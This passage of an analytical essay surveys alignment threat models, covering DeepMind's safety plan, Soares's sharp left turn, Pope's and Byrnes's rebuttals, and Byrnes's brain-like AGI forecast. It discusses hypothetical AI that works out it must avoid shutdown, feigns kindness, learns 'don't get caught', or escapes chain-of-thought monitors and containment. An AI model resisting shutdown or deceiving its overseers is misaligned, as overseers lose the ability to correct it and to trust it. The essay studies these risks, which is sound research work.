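Goal drift could result from in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given while its weights stay the same. If this became powerful enough, a model might revise its basic concepts during a task. For instance, a model trained to follow a company's wishes might conclude that a company is only a collection of people and contracts, and its old goal would then no longer determine what it should do. Safety training done before release might stop applying. The plan does cover goal misgeneralization,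 in which a model appears to pursue a different goal in unfamiliar situations without further learning having caused the change.

Shah and colleagues gave three reasons to wait. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted that AI would probably lag far behind people for a long time in meta-learning, the ability to learn how to learn. ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests this skill, was designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The design that lets transformers train quickly in parallel also prevents long sequential reasoning within the network, so sufficiently powerful reasoning might require a new architecture.

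The difficulty of ARC-AGI is no longer a reason to think goal drift is distant and defer the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a newer version, ARC-AGI-3, under the standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). These scores don't show that goal drift is close, because solving such puzzles is still far from rebuilding one's concepts.

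Cotra's judgment is also old. Shah and colleagues report that by 2022 she had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040, although that doesn't show she changed her mind about meta-learning.

Models can get around the limit on sequential reasoning by writing out a chain of thought, and they now write long ones. The limit is therefore poor evidence that powerful reasoning during use is far away. It better supports the claim that such reasoning would leave a written trace for a monitor to read, at least while the architecture stays the same.

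DeepMind's safety team is preparing for the possibility that future models will have less need to reason in writing. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a method the team developed to estimate how much models with a new architecture still need written reasoning. They expect to fall back on the measures for containing an untrusted model if monitors can no longer rely on a model's chain of thought.

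The 2025 plan called for continued monitoring of AI's meta-learning ability, so that the team would notice when goal drift became more plausible. By that standard, the case for studying goal drift is much stronger now than when the team wrote the plan.

The reasons for deferring superintelligence have held up better. It would probably have abilities that nobody can list today, and Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to have replaced human ones before it arrives. They propose bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. This works only if training has produced a model that really tries to do the job well. Access limits and monitors might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do honest research, and its mistakes could be hard to detect. Deferring superintelligence therefore depends heavily on the alignment of the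 first systems that take over safety work.

### How much similarity the assumption guarantees

Filan pointed out to Albanie that a more specific assumption about the paradigm would be harder to believe but would justify more research. Albanie agreed there was a trade-off and called the assumption that the current paradigm continues one of the looser ones in the plan.

The assumption is likely to be true because it is loose. But a system could satisfy it with a new architecture, no human text in its training, no readable reasoning and weights that keep changing after release. Of the five alternatives to an LLM AI described earlier, the model with a growing memory bank and the AI that acquires agency before it understands the world would both seem to count as the current paradigm. The assumption mainly implies that future AI will use a lot of computation and will learn or search. That is enough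 to justify work on oversight in general, but not a method that depends on reading a transformer's chain of thought.

Filan also asked in the interview about an idealized Bayesian agent, which would track probabilities and choose the actions with the best expected results. Albanie first replied that the plan would need heavy revision, because the team had framed the alignment problem in terms of machine learning. Filan answered that such an agent could be uncertain about its reward and learn about it from the overseers' judgments, and Albanie largely accepted this. Amplified oversight might therefore survive even a change this large, since it may need only some way for overseers' judgments to influence the system.

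Approximate continuity concerns only how fast capabilities grow, so it doesn't make up for the loose definition. Capabilities could grow smoothly even if the next model left no written reasoning to monitor.

The 2025 plan remains the team's overall vision, but by July 2026 the team was relying on a more specific claim. Shah and Farquhar write that the team now thinks today's models are likely similar enough to future systems capable of substantially accelerating AI research that progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of transferring directly. They write that the team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided the current priorities for Gemini partly because they seemed like poor analogies for future risks. They add that choices made now may shape later systems, and that near-future Gemini models might drive the acceleration themselves.

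This is a stronger claim about similarity, but it covers only the systems that come just before an acceleration. Superintelligence itself need not resemble a language model. The short horizon fits Shah's description of the team's planning. The forum post *rohin shah on agi safety* quotes him as saying that the team often looks three months to five years ahead. Shah and Farquhar present the claim about transfer as a judgment, and it leaves open what the automated researchers would build next.

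### The premises of Anthropic and OpenAI

Shah and colleagues describe their discussion as most similar to one that Anthropic published in 2023, though they put much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. OpenAI's 2022 plan, by Jan Leike and colleagues, focused on automating alignment research. Shah and colleagues also want to automate that research when feasible, but as a way to speed it up rather than as the main goal.

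This difference shrinks if progress is fast. Filan compared DeepMind's plan with "The Checklist", a post by Sam Bowman about automating safety research, which Filan didn't take to be Anthropic's official plan. He was puzzled that DeepMind didn't make automating safety research its main target, since it would depend on that automation if progress accelerated rapidly. Albanie replied that DeepMind's plan was more diversified, and would concentrate on automated safety research if AI development sped up.

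The 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI documents described earlier depend on more specific kinds of continuity than those in DeepMind's definition of the paradigm. Anthropic's capability tests for Claude Opus 5 depend on capabilities growing smoothly, and OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra depends on the model's reasoning being readable. Shah and Farquhar see a tentative industry consensus that the chain of thought is important.

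The laboratories' research is only weak evidence of what they forecast, because a company that expected language models to be replaced within five years would still need to monitor and align the models it was already using.

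## Soares's sharp left turn, in which capabilities generalize and alignment does not

DeepMind's plan would need rethinking if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, described how such a plan could fail even if the paradigm stayed the same. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not generalize with their capabilities. He calls this transition the sharp left turn.

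### Why alignment might not keep up

Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks the team probably won't have trained it specifically for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

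Soares expects this because false beliefs and bad plans hurt a system's performance in almost any task, so training on very different tasks pushes it toward the same general reasoning skills. He calls these skills an attractor well, meaning that a system that gets close enough to them tends to acquire them. But an AI can use these skills to pursue almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force pulling its goals toward the ones its developers intended.

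Better reasoning could also undo earlier training. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities generalize far beyond the training environments, and it works out that it can't achieve its goals if someone shuts it down. It still avoids wishful thinking, as OpenMind trained it to, because that makes it more effective, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

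The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Soares notes that humans far outperform other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds. He thinks alignment is a normal scientific problem that hardly anyone is working on, not an extraordinarily difficult one. He would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, and he isn't asking for proofs of safety.

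The prediction is hard to test. Soares said in advance that he wouldn't be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as other questions, because he expects AI to improve on such measures before the turn. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected was already available in 2022, so skeptics would probably stay skeptical until too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a turn might also do so, but he couldn't say beforehand which levels. Good behavior by today's models is therefore weaker evidence against his prediction than it may seem, and for the same reason, what has happened since 2022 doesn't give it much support.

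### The component claims

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divide the scenario into claims that need separate support:

- Capabilities generalize far, to many domains that nobody optimized the system for.
- Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition.
- Humans can't intervene, because they either don't notice in time or can't fix the problem fast enough.

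They do not require the turn to be sudden. A fast jump, or a jump in every domain at once, would make the scenario more dangerous, but a turn that took a couple of years could still satisfy all three claims. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity therefore rules out only an abrupt turn.

The case for far-reaching capabilities rests on the idea that general intelligence has a core, a most effective way to update beliefs and choose actions. Humans show that such generality is possible, but not that training neural networks is likely to find it. The case for alignment failure rests on alignment lacking a similarly simple core, and on the suspicion that a capable agent will naturally resist correction. The claim about intervention is partly political, since people who could coordinate to stop would have more time, and Soares's attractor well doesn't support it.

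### How a turn could happen without a new architecture

In most of the mechanisms that Krakovna and colleagues propose, the AI does much of its learning outside the training algorithm, as human culture accumulates outside the genes. A model might write documents for itself, or search for prompts that make it work better, and so improve faster than it does through gradient descent. If it had a memory, its knowledge might grow to a critical point, after which safety methods that had worked before might fail. An input that explained a better way to reason might let the model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's worth.

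Training itself could produce the change by finding a general method of learning that replaces separate tricks for separate domains. Capabilities could jump suddenly if one missing skill holds back many others. For example, a model might already plan and persuade fairly well but not understand that it is an AI in training, or how its developers use it. Once it understood this, its existing skills would become much more useful to it.

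A transformer with fixed weights can write notes, read them back and follow a better method, and gradient descent can already produce models that learn from text in their context. None of these mechanisms needs a new architecture, so a system could resemble today's language models in architecture and training and still go through a sharp left turn. The failure would be in how its motives generalize. Some of the mechanisms are similar to the goal drift that DeepMind's plan set aside.

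*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post on LessWrong, describes another way the turn could happen within ordinary training. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. A more coherent agent would score better, so gradient descent moves the network toward one. But the coherent agent stores its goals differently, and gradient descent need not preserve the old ones.

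The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and cites no experiment. The mechanism is also limited, because the coherent agent must still do well in whatever alignment training is under way, so its goals can differ only in ways the training doesn't penalize. The failure Soares has in mind is still possible, since it appears in situations the training never covered.

### Human evolution as evidence

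Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in spreading their genes, including through relatives. Because they couldn't reason about genes, it worked through hunger and sexual desire. Humans can now reason about genes, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of spreading them, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile their capabilities rose sharply, and with machines they can fly faster and higher and carry more weight than any other animal.

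Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that humans made such a leap but attributes it to a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution selects learning processes and doesn't pass on what individuals learn. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. Other animals lose all that learning at death, but culture let humans pass some of it on. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

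AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and don't erase a model after every small adjustment to its design. They train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old runs wouldn't help much. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfect reuse of all the earlier runs would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's computation. Pope argues that to recreate the human leap, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, leave human goals out of its reward and never supervise it.

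He also rejects the lesson about alignment. Each human brain learns from its own surroundings, so in machine learning terms an ancient human and a modern one are two training runs on different data. Their differences are poor evidence about how one trained model will behave in a new environment.

Pope's objection works well against using the speed of the human leap to forecast the speed of AI progress. It doesn't affect the attractor argument, which doesn't depend on knowing how humans evolved. The disanalogy also seems weaker after a model's release than during training. A model with fixed weights may work out something useful in one session and lose it when the session ends, much as an animal's learning dies with it. How much a developer would gain by saving such lessons depends on how many are both new and correct.

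Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they seek out their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working if it does. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. Giving a model the ability to retrieve documents, for instance, might change which settings work best for feedback training, but ordinary engineering could fix that. His main exception is interpretability, since it depends on a network's internal structure. He also considers self-chosen training data riskier than new architectures because he thinks models get their values mostly from data.

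The list is decent evidence that alignment methods survive ordinary improvements. Soares would presumably reply that all eleven advances came before the turn. Pope suggests a good experiment in which researchers combine a random alignment technique with a random advance and measure whether the technique still works. Running it on current models would show how fragile alignment is now, but not what happens when a system starts to learn by itself.

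### Byrnes's analogy with a designer who leaves

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks a sharp left turn is still to come. He expects transformative AI to learn somewhat as the brain does, though his argument here doesn't depend on that.

In his account, open-ended progress requires a system to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains how ideas get transmitted but leaves out the selecting and building. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They can judge whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at it. AlphaZero also mastered chess without human data, by playing against itself, but it had a simulator to determine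 who had won. Proof-checking software can play that role in formal mathematics, but nothing similar exists for law, military strategy or running a business.

Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that public AI models couldn't do all of this to any significant degree, since whatever they worked out lasted only for a session unless developers trained it in. He uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to systems that can, which he distinguishes from both scaling and automated AI research. Human brains are basically the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

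He replaces natural selection with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain, a taste for sugar and other innate drives, tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are using birth control, taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring video game worlds indoors. Ev had never made genetic fitness an explicit goal in their minds, which hardly mattered in the test environment but mattered much more once humans could invent new options.

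Other writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants might settle the universe. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so nobody can say what she would have wanted. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that AI developers may be too.

This analogy is closer to AI development than Soares's, because Ev designs the drives deliberately and tests the result. It supports the modest claim that testing a system in one environment provides little evidence about how it will behave if it later transforms that environment. It is less informative about how likely the surprise is to be a catastrophe. Ev also left for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems all the time. Byrnes calls this an important difference, but he doubts that people will keep up with an AI that discovers new things by itself.

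The transition might also be gradual. Byrnes would bet against it happening in a single training run, and imagines it taking perhaps a couple of years, which he expects people to mostly waste. Christiano observes that methods tuned on checkable tasks have so far also helped with messy ones, which is one reason to expect a gradual change. If Christiano is right, the judgment that Byrnes thinks is missing may already be developing within current training methods.

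### The case that alignment generalizes farther

Some researchers hold the opposite of Soares's thesis. Their argument, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Pope, is that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a devastating plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could therefore apply them to actions far beyond its present abilities, and ask a person when it isn't sure.

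Language models make this more plausible than it was in 2022. A reader replying to Byrnes's essay points out that these models learn from court cases, philosophy books and millions of personal stories, which together describe human wishes in far more detail than Ev's few drives did.

This is strong evidence that future AI will understand what people want. Soares never doubted that a capable AI could understand it, but humans understand genetic fitness and don't care about it. So the optimistic argument holds only if the AI is motivated by what it understands, and stays motivated as it finds new options and new ways to describe the world. Byrnes thinks neither success nor failure is certain, though he leans pessimistic.

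The two sides are partly picturing different systems. When a person is involved at nearly every step, an AI's discoveries prompt the person to clarify what they want, and alignment can keep up. Byrnes agrees that people use language models this way now, but he doesn't expect it to last, so he criticizes plans for automated alignment research. He thinks AI tools might make researchers 50 percent more productive, but an AI that replaces them would already have to be the autonomous kind that needs aligning. This difficulty applies directly to DeepMind's bootstrapping proposal. The proposal's best answer is to start with systems only slightly more autonomous than the ones people can check, which works only if autonomy comes in small steps.

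Byrnes thinks even an obedient AI might not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries far more risk than benefit, and an AI that faithfully served their preferences would help them do it. This is an objection to relying on human preferences at all, and Soares's argument doesn't depend on it.

### Whether researchers could see a turn coming

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that early warning might be possible, in a post that the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists with Soares's. In BIG-Bench, a large set of tests for language models, accuracy on seven tasks rose abruptly once models reached a certain size, but the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer had been rising smoothly. Perez and Nanda suggested tracking the probability of power-seeking or deceptive answers in the same way, before models gave such answers. They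 later clarified that they hoped to predict whether such behavior would appear, not when.

Readers raised several objections. The post showed smooth curves only for tasks where accuracy jumped. If the curves look just as smooth for tasks where it never does, they can't be used to predict which abilities will emerge. In another study, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose with scale and diverged only after about 10²² training operations. Results also depend on the prompt. On a logic task called Web of Lies, models of every size scored at chance with the standard prompt, but when prompted to reason in steps, their scores rose with size from about 45 to nearly 100 percent. It also isn't clear what the correct answer would be in a test of a model's ability to hide its capabilities.

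One defender of the idea proposed settling part of this by hiding the large models' scores and asking people to predict them from the small models' scores. Accurate predictions would help with a turn that comes from scaling. They would help less with a turn that comes after release, from notes or memories that one model accumulates, because there would be no series of smaller models to extrapolate from.

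How much warning researchers get also depends on when the first turn happens. Jermyn (2022), in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, considers a first turn near human-level ability especially dangerous because researchers couldn't study failures such as deception beforehand. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so that the first turns happen while the models are still harmless. One commenter countered that researchers could also study human-level AI safely inside simulations, but another doubted that the simulations would contain it. Present models are useful for studying these failures only if researchers can make some of them fail in the same ways.

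### Soares's verdict on other research plans

In a follow-up post, Soares asks whether each research plan, if it succeeded, would keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through the sharp left turn. He writes most of the discussion as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their plans.

| Proposal | Soares's response |
|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful, then ask whether it is plotting anything | Nobody can keep an AI aimed even at a simple concept such as diamond, and truth is harder |
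| Train a second system to report what the AI knows | It may stop understanding the AI just as the AI forms new concepts |
| Divide the work among narrow AI services | They will be too weak, or one will contain the whole alignment problem |
| Find a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, then publish it | This assumes a solution and adds further steps |
| Use interpretability to understand the AI | Worth doing, but the tools must work after the turn and allow people to redirect the AI |
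| Find a common format for concepts that even an alien mind would share | This addresses the central problem, though he doubts it will work |

The exchange with Vivek Hebbar gets closest to the main disagreement. Soares has him say that every training step teaches an AI a little about how to succeed and a little about what to value, so enough training on the right objective should produce both capability and alignment. Soares answers that many capability gains won't come from training steps. He argues that humans learn much of what they can do from textbooks rather than inheriting it through their genes, and that an AI could gain capabilities in the same way without becoming more aligned.

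Another imaginary opponent, whom Soares calls "a fairly straw version" of someone with intuitions like Rohin Shah's, proposes to train AI while paying attention to the goals it might form, and hope for the best. The plan that Shah and his colleagues published three years later includes much more, such as measures to contain a model whose training has failed. But its central method is still to improve the training signal, and Soares would probably say that no training signal shapes what an AI learns outside training.

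Soares concludes that the large majority of hours worked in the field are not spent trying to solve the problem he expects to kill everyone. He compares the field to a pandemic preparedness field that mostly encourages people to eat well. He makes exceptions for interpretability, work on the format of concepts, and the theoretical research of Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI supports. Even in these areas, he expects researchers would need a century to understand minds well enough to align them if progress continued at the past decade's rate.

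Soares's verdict on other research plans depends on his prediction of a sharp left turn. If most gains continue to come from training that people control, several of the plans he dismisses address the real problem, and the theoretical work is harder to justify. Soares calls this assuming the problem away. His critics can fairly answer that he hasn't shown the problem exists, and he says himself that the post summarizes his views without fully arguing for them. His advice to try many different approaches is more convincing than his ranking of them. He would be more hopeful if there were a hundred fairly independent research programs aimed at the central problem, even if he expected any given one to fail.

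### MIRI's move toward governance

In 2022 Soares had little hope for political solutions. He thought the chance of getting the leading AI developers to cooperate had passed in late 2015, and he didn't believe governments could regulate AI worldwide. He thought officials couldn't tell good safety plans from bad ones, and that the cost of building a dangerous AI was falling every year. He still endorsed the attempt and agreed that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, but he suggested that anyone who expected to achieve it for AI practice on pandemics first.

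MIRI has since shifted its efforts toward governance, which is why *The Problem* calls for an aggressive policy response. Soares's estimates also support this shift. If alignment needs something like a century of theory at the old pace, and AI is likely to arrive much sooner, slowing AI down is worth trying even with a low chance of success.

Soares's account of the evidence makes that strategy harder, however. A halt requires governments to act before the turn, but he expects skeptics to see almost nothing new until it happens. MIRI would have to persuade them with arguments, or with failures in current systems that Soares considers weak evidence about the real danger. Christiano is much more optimistic about alignment, but he now also wants international coordination. He can more easily cite those failures as evidence because he expects the same causes to be present in future systems.

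## Byrnes's forecast of brain-like AGI

Byrnes's version of the sharp left turn could apply to any AI that keeps learning by itself, but he expects brain-like AI to be the first to do so. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent. He expects a small group to build superintelligence with a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's, while the rest of the world has barely noticed the method.

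Byrnes calls such a system brain-like AGI. It would use the algorithmic tricks that let people invent science and build companies, but its builders wouldn't have to copy a brain neuron by neuron or give it human drives. He counts it as machine learning, so it would probably fit the loose definition of the current paradigm in Google DeepMind's plan. Yet it would lack most of the language model properties that safety research relies on, including abilities learned by imitating text, fixed weights and a need for enormous computing power.

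### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes starts by noting that in 2025 no AI system could write a business plan, found a company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help. He believes language models never will, whatever tools or further training developers add, but he doesn't argue for this in the post. He does argue that some algorithm can do it, because people can.

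Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Humans with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets. Researchers have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a program with practical uses.

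The brain shows that a fairly compact design can reach human ability, but not that its algorithm is very different from those already in use. A commenter on the post cites Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, for the view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. The same commenter notes that several newer architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. On the other hand, people learn from far less data than language models do, and that difference needs an explanation.

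Another objection is that a better algorithm would be worth so much money that someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

### Imitation and its ceiling

Byrnes thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text. Pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it tends to write, and he thinks human brains have no such mechanism. Hearing a sentence doesn't make a person say it, and people copy others only when they want to, consciously or not. Imitation gives a model broad abilities quickly, but Byrnes thinks it is naturally limited to what humans already know.

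Brain-like AGI would have no such shortcut. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to get far beyond. He also cites the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language although they had grown up without a grammatical language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text wouldn't invent one.

In the sequel, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he still credits imitation with 99 percent of a language model's skill, even though developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, which might seem to remove the ceiling. He illustrates this with made-up odds of writing a difficult math proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the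 164 doublings in probability, or 95 percent. That share depends heavily on the invented starting figure, and choosing a longer proof would push it closer to 100 percent.

Byrnes offers better evidence in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). He cites Yue and colleagues, who found that a model without this reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as its trained version, given up to about a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues, however, reported tasks on which the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new skill. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the figure to 95 percent per step, it would succeed 36 percent of the time without having learned any new kind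 of step. He warns that these papers are already dated and didn't use the leading models.

This is a fair answer to Liu and colleagues, but it also makes the ceiling less important. If better control over familiar steps can turn an impossible task into a feasible one, it might do the same for large projects made up mostly of such steps. A commenter similarly says that a model's goals and habits of reasoning may take up very little information and still matter most for safety.

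### Byrnes's estimates

All the figures below are guesses, and Byrnes presents them that way.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system from scratch | About one consumer graphics card | His views on which computations the brain performs |
| Research between first clear relevance and superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | A simple core of intelligence; the comparison with AlphaZero |
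| Calendar time for that research | 0–2 years | Little research left to do; training runs of perhaps two weeks |
| Arrival | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 | Deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012 |

Training on a single card might take many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips. He thinks training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train a 2022 language model such as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. A commenter estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times as many, and that this much computation would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Many organizations could afford even that, so Byrnes's pessimism about regulation doesn't depend on the exact figure.

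Byrnes's more important estimate is that once a new method is clearly relevant to general AI, reaching superintelligence will take 0–30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence after millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. Language models have made it harder for a new method to look clearly relevant, because it will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things they can't. By then, he expects it to be nearly finished. He doesn't rule out a single training run that reaches both clear relevance and superintelligence in the same week.

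This forecast doesn't require AI to improve itself. In a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the speed of progress equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. People who expect language models to improve very quickly usually imagine that AIs will multiply the effort by doing the research. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone finds the right method. He therefore expects superintelligence to appear before its developers have released any earlier version, and perhaps before they have used one much themselves.

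### The case for a slower takeoff

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that people will have a worse version of a powerful new method before they have the complete one. The early version will probably be inefficient, so the first useful systems will need huge clusters. For example, an early system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt expects someone to automate big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

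Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation, or with language models themselves, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes answers that imitation would get in the way. If a device in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob said, she would learn less than if she could ask him what he meant. Greenblatt replies that developers only have to find some way of using human data, not necessarily that one. This seems right, because they could try many combinations and would need only one to work.

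Even AlphaZero supports a sudden jump less than it seems to. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computation improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. He puts the gap between a skilled human and a strongly superhuman player at about 5.5 standard deviations, which would take 30 to 300 times more computation to cross. For future AI at the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so crossing the same gap would take roughly 40,000 times more computation. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the human range.

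Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AGI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt observes that, if this comparison holds, language models would first automate a large share of human work. A new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources, which is quite different from a discovery in a basement.

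Another commenter objects that natural selection works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations, perhaps 20, that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found a few of them might therefore have a weak or expensive AGI and still have a lot of work ahead. A third participant answers that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place. Byrnes likewise expects incomplete versions of the brain's algorithm to do nothing that language models can't already do.

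That may be true of the early pieces, but it gives little reason to think the last ones will be easy to find. The range of 0–30 person-years therefore looks like the weakest part of the forecast. If the work takes longer, researchers will have early versions to test, but Byrnes's account of such systems' motivations could still be correct.

### Why he expects such AI to be ruthless

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes classifies brain-like AGI as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The system learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the outcomes of possible plans. A learned component called the critic rates the plans, and the system carries out the highest-rated one. The programmers write a reward function, which corrects the critic as results come in. Byrnes locates the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make food pleasant when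 a person is hungry and make injury painful.

Nothing in this design makes the system care about other people. If it sees Ahmed line up and get ice cream, it learns that lining up leads to ice cream, but this affects its behavior only if it already wants ice cream. It could also understand Ahmed's feelings without sympathizing with him, as a hunter understands prey. The system would cooperate when doing so serves its goals, as it does in most situations, and stop when it doesn't. Byrnes concludes that without new alignment techniques, a brain-like AGI that seemed kind would almost certainly be pretending.

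Byrnes doesn't think this is true of today's models, and he attributes the difference to imitation. People who behave kindly in text usually stay kind when circumstances change, so a model that imitates them usually does too. Training on human feedback then removes rude and incoherent behavior. This training doesn't distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that lasts only until an opportunity comes, so it leaves the ratio between them roughly as pretraining set it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favors whatever succeeds, and he thinks it gradually shifts that ratio toward ruthlessness.

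Brain-like AGI wouldn't go through this kind of pretraining, so it wouldn't pick up sincere kindness from human text. On this account, the good behavior of a model such as Claude comes from imitating people, so it is only weak evidence about how a system that learns in another way would behave.

Byrnes expects the obvious remedy, rewarding the system for behavior that people rate as good, to fail. Human feedback works on language models because it adjusts them gently, and developers often penalize changes that take a model too far from its pretrained state. Stronger optimization finds nonsense that scores well. But a brain-like system would have to build all its behavior from reward, so gentle adjustment would leave it incapable. Rewarding good conduct could also teach either "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught", and Byrnes expects the system to learn the second.

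The argument gives a good reason not to extrapolate from Claude, but Byrnes's near certainty about the outcome is harder to justify. Existing reinforcement learning agents exploit badly written rewards, but none can plan across the whole range of human activity. By Byrnes's own account, people also use reinforcement learning, and most aren't ruthless, so the outcome depends heavily on the reward function.

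Greenblatt thinks the available tools would help with such a system too. He expects human feedback, interpretability and methods for containing untrusted AI to carry over to a system like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game.

### What Byrnes wants researchers to do

If Byrnes is right about timing, researchers have to prepare while the new method still looks irrelevant. He wants them to work out a technical alignment plan and protocols for testing brain-like AGI in isolation. Until there is such a system to experiment on, they can study brains.

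In his own research, Byrnes tries to explain how the brain produces compassion and the wish to fit in. He guesses that the genome builds these drives into the reward function with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he wants to find out what that code is. He suspects that the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. A similar reward function might shape an AI's motives in a way that rewarding good conduct can't.

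Byrnes is more hopeful about this problem than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, partly because he thinks programmers will be able to choose an AI's innate drives directly. But he says nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

Byrnes expects little from amplified oversight, the central method in DeepMind's plan. Suppose a strong AI has spent six months planning a company, and a weaker one checks one decision in a thousand. The weaker AI can't judge that decision without learning most of what the stronger one learned, which would mean nearly repeating the project. Its motives might also change as it learned. And he doesn't know how to make even the weaker brain-like AI trustworthy.

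He also objects to using such systems for alignment research because, by the time they are good enough to contribute, he expects superintelligence to need only a little more work and to be much easier to achieve than alignment. This objection depends on his estimate of 0–30 person-years. If Greenblatt is right, inefficient versions could be available for a year or more, leaving time for useful safety work, provided people could trust the results.

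If Byrnes's hardware estimate is roughly right, regulating computing power would also achieve little, because tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He worries that campaigns against language models could backfire, because researchers trying to replace these models can present their own work as the safer alternative.

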